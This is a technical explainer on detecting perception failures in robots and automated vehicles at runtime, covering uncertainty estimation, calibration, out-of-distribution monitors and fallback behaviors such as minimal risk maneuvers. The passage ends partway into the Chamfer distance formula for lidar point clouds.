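# Detecting perception failure at runtime and falling back to conservative behavior

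## What perception failure is and what a robot can do about it

Robots and automated vehicles act on an estimate of their surroundings. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) provide measurements. Software, today usually a deep neural network, uses these measurements to estimate quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead or an aircraft's offset from the runway centerline. A controller uses these estimates to compute steering, braking or thrust. The sensors and the estimation software form the perception system.

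When the perception system's estimate is wrong, the controller keeps acting on it. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, a component that checks the perception system's output during operation and raises an alarm when it looks unreliable. The robot then switches to a fallback, a behavior that does not depend on the failed perception. A car can slow down or pull over, a drone can land, a legged robot can sit, an arm can hold still, and any of them can ask a person for help.

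Robots still need runtime monitoring after testing before deployment. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) notes that most methods for proving properties of a network at design time do not scale to the large networks that robots use, and that a robot in the open meets conditions absent from its training and test data. Designers often cannot avoid these problems by leaving the network out. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, see no alternative to machine learning for finding pedestrians in camera images.

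### A car drives into fog

Suppose a car travels at 24 m/s (about 86 km/h) toward a stopped truck and can brake at 6 m/s². Control engineers often express safety as a function *h* of the true state *x* that must stay at or above zero. Here a suitable function is

$$h(x) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *d* is the gap to the truck, *v* the speed and *a* the braking deceleration. The car needs 24²/12 = 48 m to stop, so it is safe as long as the gap is at least 48 m. But the controller has no access to *x*. It computes *h* from the estimate, written *x̂*.

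In clear air the estimated gap is off by a few meters at most. The designer allows for a 5 m error and has the car brake when the estimated gap falls to 53 m. In fog, the camera image loses contrast and the network places the truck 25 m too far away. The car therefore starts braking when the real gap is 28 m, and hits the truck at about 56 km/h.

The controller acted correctly on the estimate it was given, and a proof of its safety would still hold for the truck as estimated. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) states the general problem: the estimate equals the true state plus an error, and a control input that ignores the error can violate the safety constraint.

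One remedy is to design the controller to allow for perception error. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020), Dean and colleagues tighten the controller's safety condition by adding a buffer that grows with the assumed error bound. The guarantee holds as long as the real error stays within that bound, but Yun and Azizan observe that the error can far exceed it on unfamiliar sensor data.

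Averaging over time does little to correct the errors of learned perception. It partly cancels textbook sensor noise, which scatters around the true value. But according to *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022), the errors of learned perception can be wildly biased and can depend on the robot's state. If fog makes the truck look 25 m too far away in one frame, it probably does so in the next frame as well.

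### How large an error is too large

Every estimate is somewhat wrong, so "the perception system made an error" cannot be the definition of failure. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, define it relative to a tolerated set. Let the error at time *t* be $e_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$. The designer picks a set of acceptable errors, for example

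$$\mathcal{E} = \{\, e : \|Ae\|_\infty \le \alpha \,\}$$

where the matrix *A* weights the components of the error (a meter of sideways offset may matter more than a meter along the road) and *α* caps the largest weighted component. A perception fault is a moment when $e_t$ lies outside the set. The controller must be safe for every error inside it.

The designer has to choose *A* and *α*, and any choice involves a trade-off. If the designer of the foggy car tolerates an error of 25 m, the car stays safe in the fog but must begin braking at 73 m on sunny days too. With a tolerance of 1 m, the car can wait until 49 m, but an ordinary error of 2 m then counts as a perception fault and calls for a fallback. Sinha and colleagues similarly note that a larger set makes normal operation more cautious, while a smaller one makes the system quicker to abandon normal operation. The right size depends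 on the controller and the task, so a network's benchmark score cannot determine it.

Computing $e_t$ requires the true state, which the robot can only estimate. A monitor therefore cannot check directly for a perception fault during operation and has to infer one from indirect signs.

Fields define "fault" differently. In ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctioning electronics, a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, such as a cracked lens, and the wrong value that results is an error. The term "perception fault" instead refers to an excessive error, whatever caused it.

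### Where the errors come from

Some perception failures start in the sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogs these faults for cameras, lidar and radar. Camera pixels die and lenses crack. Lidar lasers lose power with age, which shortens their range, and the scanning mechanism wears out. Radar has fewer parts that wear out, though its amplifiers can weaken. Heat and vibration can shift a sensor out of calibration, so that it still works but points in slightly the wrong direction. The software inside the sensor can also fail before any neural network receives the data.

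Weather, glare and dirt degrade the performance of sensors that have no faults. Fog lowers the contrast of camera images and scatters lidar pulses, so that fewer return, and from shorter distances. Radar works well in fog, but dirt on its cover weakens the signal, and reflective surroundings produce ghost objects. Because no part has broken, safety engineers treat these conditions under a separate standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards from insufficient performance. Possenti and colleagues add a category for combinations of causes that together produce effects none would produce alone.

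Other causes involve a mismatch between the situation and the system's design. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, such as place, weather, light and speed, in which a system is meant to work. If the car's designers specified clear weather, the fog is outside the ODD and the car should not have been driving itself there.

Even inside the ODD, the input may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case it is called out-of-distribution (OOD). Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several forms of OOD input. The look of the image may change while its content stays ordinary, as with sensor noise or dusk. Familiar objects may look unfamiliar, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained on summer images. An object may also fit none of the model's categories. A dog crossing the road is a standard example, because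 a widely used training set of street images has no class for dogs, so a model trained on it cannot label the dog correctly.

Every network also makes some errors on ordinary inputs, even when the scene resembles the training data, the sensors work, and the weather is fine. Attackers can provoke such errors with changes to an image too small for a person to notice.

### From fault tolerance to robot introspection

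Pairing error detection with recovery comes from fault-tolerant computing, where engineers accepted that testing would not catch every fault. Roboticists adopted the idea under names such as "safety kernel" and "safety bag". Ferreira and colleagues note that these older monitors checked the robot's decisions but often assumed the state estimate was correct. A typical rule compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser detects.

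Aviation developed a related concept, called integrity, for satellite navigation. A receiver with more satellites in view than it needs compares their signals, and it must warn the pilot within a fixed time if the position error may exceed a fixed limit. The error limit and the alarm deadline can both be applied to robots. The physics of the measurement is harder to transfer, because street scenes lack the simple geometric model that satellite ranges have.

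In the 2010s roboticists turned to failures in learned perception. According to Rahman and colleagues, Grimmett and colleagues used "introspection" to mean a classifier's ability to assess its own confidence, and argued that the usual performance metrics were inadequate for choosing classifiers for mission-critical robots. Zhang and colleagues trained a second model to predict from an image whether a vision system would fail on it, and Daftry and colleagues applied the idea to a small drone. "Introspective perception" now means using a learned model to predict when and where a given perception system will be wrong.

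The older kind of rule is hard to apply to camera images. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for a moving vehicle. A laser cannot tell the two apart, and a car that stops for everything is hardly usable. A camera image contains the information needed to tell them apart, but extracting it takes a learned model of the kind the monitor is supposed to check.

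### What each kind of monitor can see

Separate research communities worked on monitoring and used the same words differently. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into ODD monitoring, OOD monitoring and out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitoring. A model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right, so an OMS input is any input it gets wrong, whether or not that input resembles the training data. Two networks trained on the same data can have different scopes.

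An ODD monitor checks stated rules, often with the help of additional sensors. For an aircraft that finds the runway by camera, the rules might require that it be within 3 nautical miles of the runway, with a roll angle within 10 degrees, in daylight and without fog. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors can confirm the distance and roll angle without any image. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can verify them and regulators can certify them. However, the monitor does not detect problems the rules leave out, such as a smeared lens on a correctly positioned aircraft or a perception error on an ordinary input.

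OOD monitoring, as Dario and colleagues define it, compares the input with the training data before the network processes it. A simple version measures properties such as an image's brightness or the number of edges in it, and rejects images with extreme values. This could catch the fog without a rule written for fog. But the monitor doesn't account for what the network can handle, so it rejects some unfamiliar images that the network would process correctly. It also accepts familiar-looking images that the network gets wrong.

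An OMS monitor runs after the network has processed the input. It may check for unusual internal activations, low confidence scores, high estimated uncertainty, or results that make no sense over time, such as a truck that vanishes for one frame. Of the three kinds of monitor, it is the only one that might catch errors on ordinary inputs. But it depends on the network it monitors, so a disturbance that corrupts the network's output can corrupt the monitor's evidence too. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, add that output checks are limited because networks tend to give wrong answers with high confidence in unfamiliar situations, and that internal checks often need a lot of computation.

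Much of what the literature calls OOD detection uses the network's internal features or outputs, and Dario and colleagues reclassify all of it as OMS detection. This is sensible because an odd activation may mean either that the input is odd or that the network has misread a normal one. But relabeling an unusualness score does not make it an error detector, so they insist on testing OMS monitors against the network's actual errors rather than against unfamiliar inputs.

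The three kinds of monitor overlap less than one might expect. In the runway-detection experiment of Dario and colleagues, the monitors' combined benefit was close to the sum of their separate benefits. Schotschneider and colleagues, who group monitors by whether they observe inputs, internal layers or outputs, likewise conclude that no single monitor covers every risk.

### From alarm to fallback and back

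Most monitors produce a score, and a decision rule turns the score into an action. The simplest rule is a threshold above which the robot leaves normal operation. A finer rule considers the cause of the failure. According to Ferreira and colleagues, a backup sensor can help when the camera is noisy but not when a pedestrian is strangely dressed, and a robot that meets an object of unknown category should not count on getting a better estimate. The rule can also choose a degraded mode, in which the robot continues at a lower speed, with wider margins or on a narrower task. Instead of switching modes, Yun and Azizan increase the safety margin as the measured uncertainty grows.

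The fallback has to use whatever information is still reliable. Sinha and colleagues assume that some measurements, such as those from inertial sensors, stay accurate when the perception network fails, and they plan so that the robot can always reach a safe state using only those measurements. This assumption should be checked in every application, because one condition can disable several supposedly independent safeguards at once (common-cause failure), as when fog degrades both the camera and the lidar.

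Road vehicles have their own vocabulary for fallbacks, much of it from J3016, a document in which the engineering body SAE International defines the levels of driving automation:

- A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a standstill, to which a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not finish the trip, as the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) explains; the minimal risk maneuver is the way there.
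- A takeover request, in SAE's words a "request to intervene", is a signal that a person in the vehicle should promptly begin or resume driving.
- Remote assistance is information or advice from a distant person while the vehicle keeps control of its own motion, which distinguishes it from remote driving, where that person brakes and steers.

A vehicle's level of driving automation determines whether it can use a takeover request. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* says that at level 3 the user must be ready to respond, perhaps with a few seconds' notice. At levels 4 and 5, the vehicle must not rely on the user.

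The vocabulary is not fully settled. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the minimal risk condition ambiguous. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A month earlier, a proposed amendment to the draft regulations, GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026), would have replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a fallback to a "mitigated risk" condition.

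If the fallback did not end the trip, the robot also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. If the same threshold controls both the fallback and the return, a score that hovers near it makes a car alternately brake and accelerate. A designer can prevent this by requiring the score to stay low for some time before the car resumes normal operation. Some methods that Yun and Azizan review steer the robot back toward familiar conditions so that perception can recover. These methods can fail when the robot cannot avoid unfamiliar input or reacts too late.

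The first way the scheme can fail is a silent failure, a perception fault for which no alarm comes in time to act. The time from the start of the fault to the alarm is called the detection delay. If the fog begins when the truck is 100 m away, the car has 52 m, or about 2.2 seconds, before it must brake. An alarm after three seconds cannot prevent the crash, so it counts as a silent failure, just as a missing alarm does.

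A false alarm is an alarm raised when the output was good enough for the task. False alarms can cause harm, because a car that stops for no reason blocks traffic, and a person who receives many needless requests may stop taking them seriously.

The third way is an unsafe fallback, where the monitor correctly detects a perception failure but the robot's response causes harm. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that lands as soon as its vision fails and comes down in trees or on a road. The car in the fog could brake to a standstill in its lane and be hit from behind. False alarms can therefore cause harm too, and a designer who lowers the alarm threshold to catch more perception faults also triggers more unnecessary fallbacks.

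## Why a network can be confidently wrong

Most perception networks already output a confidence score with each detection, and the car in the fog could slow down whenever that score falls. This is the simplest alarm and needs no extra sensor, but the score often stays high even when the network places the truck 25 m too far away. More elaborate uncertainty estimates can miss such errors for some of the same reasons.

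### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

An estimate can be uncertain because of noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) or ignorance in the model (epistemic uncertainty). A distant truck is an example of the first. It covers only a few pixels, and several distances fit those pixels about equally well. More training images would not help, because the measurement lacks the information. A truck in fog is an example of the second if the network's training images all show clear weather, because its training did not determine how it should respond to fog. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) calls the first type irreducible and the second reducible, since more data would shrink it.

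Softmax confidence, the most common estimate, mixes the two. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class *k*, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The confidence is the largest $p_k$. It looks like a probability, but training only raises the correct class's score on the training images. A confidence of 0.5 could come from a blurry object or an unfamiliar one.

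For a quantity such as distance, the network can output a variance σ² next to its estimate *x̂*. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, train object detectors this way, with a loss that for a true value $x_0$ equals

$$\frac{(\hat{x}-x_0)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

For a given error, this loss is smallest when σ equals the error's size. The network therefore learns to set σ to the usual size of its errors on similar training images, which is an estimate of noise.

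Two other methods get at ignorance by producing several predictions for one image. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network *T* times, and average the results:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, W_t)$$

Here $W_t$ is the set of weights that remain active in pass *t*. A deep ensemble uses the same average, but each $W_t$ comes from a separate network trained from its own random starting weights.

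The spread of the predictions helps to separate ignorance from noise. Let *H* be the entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. Then

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(p_t) + I$$

where the first term on the right measures noise and *I*, the mutual information, measures disagreement. Suppose four networks each give a pedestrian probability of 0.5. The average is 0.5, the total is 1 bit, and all of it is noise. If two networks give 1 and two give 0, the average is again 0.5 and the total again 1 bit, but now all of it is disagreement.

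Evidential networks try to make the same separation in one pass. In the scheme of Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir's *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of *K* classes, and

$$S = \sum_{k}(e_k + 1), \qquad p_k = \frac{e_k+1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

With two classes and 50 units of evidence for each, both probabilities are 0.5 and the ignorance *u* is about 0.02. With no evidence, the probabilities are still 0.5 but *u* is 1. Müller and colleagues point out that estimating *u* this way requires a special loss function or a changed architecture.

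### Confidence far from the training data

A large family of networks can become more confident as inputs move far from the training data. *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. An input moving along a ray away from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, the raw scores grow in proportion to distance, and so does the gap between the top class and the rest. Under a mild condition, softmax confidence approaches 1 along almost every ray.

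For example, if the two raw scores in a two-class network differ by 2.2, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−2.2), or 0.90. If the input moves outward until the difference doubles to 4.4, the confidence rises to 0.988. The implied chance of error drops from one in ten to about one in eighty without any new evidence.

The theorem is about a limit that camera images cannot reach, since pixel values have a maximum. Fog also moves pixel values toward a uniform gray, not outward. So the result does not predict high confidence for every foggy image, but it does show that we cannot rely on the architecture itself to lower confidence away from the training data. The same caution applies to a predicted variance or amount of evidence, because both are also outputs of the same network.

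### Shared mistakes and lost details

An ensemble reveals ignorance only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose five networks estimate the gap to the truck as 50, 52, 53, 54 and 56 m when the real gap is 28 m. The average is 53 m with a standard deviation of 2 m, which looks like a precise measurement, yet the error is more than twelve times the spread. For member estimates $\mu_m$ with average $\bar\mu$ and true value *y*,

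$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-y)^2 = (\bar\mu-y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

With these numbers, 629 = 625 + 4. The ensemble can compute the 4 during operation, but computing the shared error of 625 requires the true distance.

Ensemble members share errors because they usually share training data. If every training image shows clear weather, five networks can all learn that a pale, low-contrast truck is a distant one. Starting them from different weights does little to prevent this. Dropout has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, since all its passes use parts of a single trained network. The detector in *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) makes five sets of predictions in one pass and blocks the exchange of information between the sets, because highly correlated predictions make uncertainty estimates less accurate.

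Information can also disappear inside the network. A network converts an image *x* into internal features φ(*x*), then computes its outputs from them. Training keeps the details in φ that help tell the training classes apart, and other details may be lost. Suppose a network without a class for dogs gives a dog on the road the same features as bare asphalt. Then the softmax confidence, variance and evidence are identical for the two images, because the network computes them all from φ. Tests that measure how far the features lie from familiar ones also fail.

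Ensemble members with separate feature extractors may lose different details, which would make their predictions disagree. But running a full ensemble takes a lot of compute, and designers reduce this by sharing the feature extractor. The five-member ensemble that Yang and colleagues tested shared one frozen image encoder and had separate networks only for the later stages.

### Calibration is an average

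A confidence score has good calibration if it matches the observed accuracy. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 70%, about 70 should be correct, in the example of Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*. Researchers usually measure the mismatch by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence and computing the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

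where bin *b* holds $n_b$ of the *n* predictions.

A network with zero calibration error can still be dangerously overconfident in some conditions. Suppose it makes 1,000 detections, each with a confidence of 0.9, 900 in clear weather and 100 in fog. If 855 of the clear-weather detections and 45 of the foggy ones are right, overall accuracy is 90% and calibration is perfect, but accuracy in fog is only 45%. Conformal calibration, which sets an alarm's threshold from held-out examples, likewise guarantees an error rate over many cases, not for a particular image.

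The most common recalibration method, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant that engineers fit on held-out data. In the earlier example, a constant of 2 turns the 4.4 back into 2.2 and the confidence of 0.988 back into 0.90. This brings confidence closer to the network's actual accuracy, but for a two-class score it doesn't change how the images rank by confidence. Once the designer adjusts the threshold to match, the alarm catches exactly the same errors as before.

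### Objects that carry no uncertainty

All these uncertainty estimates describe something the network has output. An object detector outputs boxes, each with a class, a confidence and perhaps a variance. If it misses a stopped truck, it outputs no box for the truck and therefore no uncertainty estimate for it.

Detectors also discard, by design, every box whose confidence is below a threshold. This can make an uncertainty method look safer than it is. Müller and colleagues compared standard dropout with DropBlock, a variant that switches off whole patches of the internal image. DropBlock produced fewer false boxes, which earlier work had counted in its favor. But in a bad-weather scene, it also missed vehicles that the other methods found.

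To use an empty detection list as evidence that no obstacle is present, a robot needs the detector's miss rate. Say there is a 10% chance of an obstacle ahead and the detector reports nothing. If it misses 5% of such obstacles and never reports one that isn't there, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If it misses 60%, the chance falls only to about 6%. *SAFARI* (2026) describes an autonomous inspection system whose detector attaches a confidence to each find but provides no miss rate, so the system cannot convert a non-detection directly into evidence of absence. Transparency, background contrast, lighting and lens flare all affect whether the detector finds an object that is large enough to see.

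Software that tracks objects over time can bridge short gaps in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyzes a case in which the tracker loses a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. But a tracker can only keep track of a car that the detector has found at least once.

Riedlinger and colleagues attack the problem directly with a network that predicts the density λ of object centers at every point of the image. The probability that a region *A* contains no center is then

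$$P(A \text{ empty}) = \exp\left(-\int_A \lambda(\xi)\,d\xi\right)$$

A second version also predicts the sizes of the boxes and gives the probability that no box overlaps the region. Riedlinger and colleagues placed 50 random 1,000-pixel rectangles on each street image and compared the predicted probabilities with how often the rectangles were actually empty. The second version's calibration error was between 0.07 and 0.11, depending on the underlying network. Two standard detectors had an error of 0.99, close to the worst possible value, but this figure calls for some caution because the researchers had to construct an emptiness probability for those detectors from scores meant for another purpose.

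Networks that label every pixel do not solve the problem either. If each of a region's 1,000 pixels has a 0.999 probability of being road, treating the pixels as independent gives only a 0.37 probability that the whole region is road, and a car that relied on this estimate would brake on a clear road.

The new network was less accurate at ordinary detection than the two standard detectors, with a mean average precision (the standard accuracy score, out of 100) of 49 to 55, compared with their 57 and 59. Its designers acknowledge that it estimates only the uncertainty due to noise in the data. It was also tested on images similar to its training images, so in fog it might well report with high confidence that an area is empty.

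### Do newer estimators hold up under shifted data?

In the classic test of these methods, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary data and then applied corruptions such as blur and noise at increasing strength. Calibration worsened for every method. Temperature scaling did well on clean data but fell behind as the corruption grew. Deep ensembles generally held up best, even with only about five members.

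Those networks mostly assigned one label to a whole image. A robot's detector must find and locate many objects, and researchers have since repeated the test on detectors. Yang and colleagues trained a camera detector on clear street scenes and tested it on similar scenes with simulated fog and 150 m visibility. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a camera detector and a lidar detector on ten kinds of simulated corruption, each at three strengths. Their method measures how familiar each detected object's features are and lowers the detection's confidence if they are unfamiliar.

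| Test | Estimator | Calibration error, ordinary data (%) | Calibration error, shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, camera | Single network | 11.8 | 17.1 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| | Five-member ensemble | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| Beemelmanns and colleagues, camera | Single network | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| | Recalibrated per class | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| | Recalibrated with familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 |
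| Beemelmanns and colleagues, lidar | Single network | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| | Recalibrated per class | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| | Recalibrated with familiarity | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The two studies match boxes to objects differently, so their absolute numbers are not comparable. Within each study, the newer estimates are clearly better than a plain confidence score. But most of the gain in the second study comes from ordinary recalibration with a separate correction for each object class. The familiarity measure improves the result by only about 0.2 percentage points under corruption. It helped more when the researchers trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. Even the best estimates became two to four times worse when the data shifted.

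The studies disagree about ensembles. Yang and colleagues found that the ensemble had the best calibration, a result they had no reason to favor because it competed with their own method. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that six-member ensembles did slightly worse than a single uncalibrated network, even on ordinary data. They blame the merging step, in which the software decides which boxes from the six networks refer to the same object. In crowded scenes, it lumps neighboring traffic cones and barriers together. An ensemble's advantage in classifying images may therefore not carry over to a detector.

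Calibration error also leaves out objects that the detector missed. In the fog test, the ensemble's calibration error rose by only 2.3 points while its mean average precision fell from 38.8 to 26.4. The calibration error covers only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.3, so a pedestrian the ensemble missed in the fog does not affect it.

Müller and colleagues tested whether three detectors become more uncertain as their accuracy falls, using everyday photographs and then images of bad weather, paintings, sketches and tattoos. For the older Faster R-CNN with dropout, precision fell from 0.27 on everyday photographs to 0.17 in bad weather and 0.06 on tattoos, while average entropy rose from 0.80 to 1.10 and 1.57. A monitor needs uncertainty to rise in this way when precision falls. In two newer detectors, YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, entropy hardly changed, although RT-DETRx lost 69% of its precision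 on tattoos. Part of the difference comes from averaging the newer detectors' entropy over all 80 object classes, which means that complete uncertainty about one class adds only 1/80 of a bit. Still, if a designer copied an alarm threshold from one detector to another, the alarm might never trigger.

### The case for using them anyway

A low confidence score is useful evidence of an error, even though a high score is only weak evidence that the network is right. Blur, partial occlusion and distance cause many everyday errors and also lower the score. An alarm based on the score doesn't need perfect calibration, as long as wrong estimates tend to score lower than right ones.

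According to Rahman and colleagues, Michelmore and colleagues compared several uncertainty measures for networks that steer a simulated car and found that mutual information, the disagreement term *I* above, was a promising sign of a coming crash. A crash warning is closer to what a robot needs than a calibration figure, although a simulator may leave out the conditions that cause shared errors.

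Uncertainty estimates also show some promise in depth estimation, where a network assigns a distance to every pixel. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) combines five uncertainty methods with DepthAnythingV2, a large general-purpose depth network, and shows an indoor example in which the wrong pixels are largely the uncertain ones. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) adds an uncertainty estimate to a trained network without retraining it. The method compares the predicted depth with a second prediction from a slightly altered image or altered features, then computes how strongly the mismatch depends on the network's internal features. It identified unreliable pixels on two standard benchmarks, but it could still miss a bias that affects both predictions equally, such as fog that makes everything look farther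 away.

Estimating uncertainty often takes little extra computation. Softmax confidence needs none, and recalibration takes a few arithmetic operations per box. Yang and colleagues measured that five dropout passes in parallel raised the running time of the detector's final stage from 10.7 to 18.4 milliseconds. The ensemble took 53.4 milliseconds because its members ran one after another, and it roughly doubled the number of stored weights. At 24 m/s, the car in the fog travels about 20 cm in the extra time added by dropout and about 1 m in that added by the ensemble.

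## Detecting unfamiliar sensor input

A monitor can also measure how closely the camera image resembles the training images, without using the network's confidence. If fog makes the image unlike all of them, the car can slow down without waiting for evidence that the estimated distance is wrong.

To detect unfamiliar input, engineers fit a description of the training data, score each new input by how far it departs from that description, and choose a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Dario and colleagues used this method to check for extreme images in their runway detector. They fitted a curve to the training images' values for brightness, color saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and marked the outermost values, for example the last 1%, as unfamiliar. The monitor rejects an image if even one of its values falls in that range.

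If each of the four properties excludes 1% of images and the properties vary independently, the monitor should reject about 4% of images that resemble the training set. It rejected about 19% of test images of 79 other runways. Some of those images show the runway from outside the approach path used in training, but such simple statistics probably also differ in new places.

### Four ways to score an input

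An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Engineers train it on familiar images only. With *E* for the compression and *D* for the reconstruction, the score is the reconstruction error:

$$s(x) = \|x - D(E(x))\|^2$$

The autoencoder's code has room only for patterns that were common in training, so the autoencoder should rebuild an unfamiliar image badly. But the reconstruction error also depends on how much detail the image contains. Dense fog hides detail, so a foggy street could have a lower error than a clear one. An unfamiliar object that fills little of the image is also easy to miss. If an overturned truck covers 2% of the image and its pixels have ten times the usual error, the total error rises by only 18%, which may be within normal variation.

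Many other scores use the monitored network's internal features φ(*x*) instead of pixels. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, trace one of the best known to Lee and colleagues, who in 2018 fitted Gaussian distributions to these features. Given the mean *μ* and covariance matrix Σ of the training features, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

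$$D^2(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu)$$

A classifier's monitor typically has one mean per class and uses the smallest distance.

For example, suppose the only features are brightness and contrast, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bright training images usually have high contrast too, with a correlation of 0.8. A sunny image has brightness 2 and contrast 2, while a foggy one has brightness 2 and contrast −2. Both are equally far from the mean in a straight line, and separate checks of brightness and contrast would treat them alike. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

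$$D^2_{\text{sun}} = \frac{4+4-1.6\cdot 4}{0.36} \approx 4.4, \qquad D^2_{\text{fog}} = \frac{4+4+1.6\cdot 4}{0.36} = 40$$

If the training features are Gaussian, 99% of them have a squared distance below 9.2. A threshold of 9.2 accepts the sunny image and rejects the foggy one. Real features have hundreds of dimensions and may fit a Gaussian poorly.

Nearest-neighbor scores avoid assuming a shape. The monitor stores the features $\phi_i$ of familiar inputs and looks for the one most similar to the new input. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use the cosine of the angle between feature vectors:

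$$s(x) = -\max_i \frac{\phi_i^\top \phi(x)}{\|\phi_i\|\,\|\phi(x)\|}$$

A score of −1 means that a stored input's features point in exactly the same direction as the new input's. In the tests on written scene descriptions, switching between this score, an average over several neighbors and the Mahalanobis distance made little difference, and the choice of features mattered more.

The energy score needs no stored data, only the classifier's raw scores $z_k$:

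$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between raw scores, while energy also depends on their size. Raw scores of 8 and 5.8 give a confidence of 0.90 and an energy of −8.1, while scores of 2.2 and 0 give the same confidence but an energy of −2.3. The higher energy suggests a less familiar input, because familiar images tend to produce large raw scores. However, raw scores can also grow large on inputs far from the training data, as they do in many ReLU networks, and the energy then falls when it should rise. The ReAct method limits this problem by clipping the largest internal activations before the network computes its raw scores.

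### Setting the threshold for video and lidar

Engineers usually set the threshold at a quantile of the scores on ordinary data, so that, say, 1% of ordinary images exceed it. Counting how many images exceed the threshold can underestimate such a small rate. If none of 1,000 ordinary frames exceeds it, the estimated false-alarm rate is zero, but a true rate of 0.3% would still produce this result about one time in twenty. At 10 frames per second, a 0.3% rate means 108 false alarms an hour. Stocco (2020) therefore fits a Gamma distribution, whose tail never quite reaches zero, to the autoencoder's errors and reads the false-alarm rate from the curve. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the curve fits the tail, where there is the least data.

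Video makes this harder because neighboring frames are nearly identical. An hour of driving gives 36,000 frames but perhaps only a few dozen distinct scenes, so the calibration set is effectively much smaller than its frame count. The similarity between frames also makes it less useful to require several alarms in a row. If 1% of ordinary frames exceeded the threshold independently, three in a row would do so about once in 28 hours. But a low sun that pushes one frame over the threshold will probably push the next hundred over too. A three-frame rule then removes few false alarms and delays every real one by two frames.

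Similar frames must also stay on the same side of the split between fitting and calibration. Dario and colleagues assigned each runway entirely to one side because images of the same runway are too similar. Nearest-neighbor monitors are especially sensitive to this overlap. If engineers calibrate one by comparing each stored frame with all the others, the best match is usually the frame just before or after. Every frame then scores as very familiar, so the threshold is set far too strict and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the vehicle drives down a new street.

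Lidar produces a point cloud, a list of points in space with no fixed order or length. An autoencoder cannot compare the original with its reconstruction pixel by pixel, so engineers match each point with the nearest point in the other cloud. For an original *P* and a reconstruction *Q*, a common error measure is the Chamfer distance:

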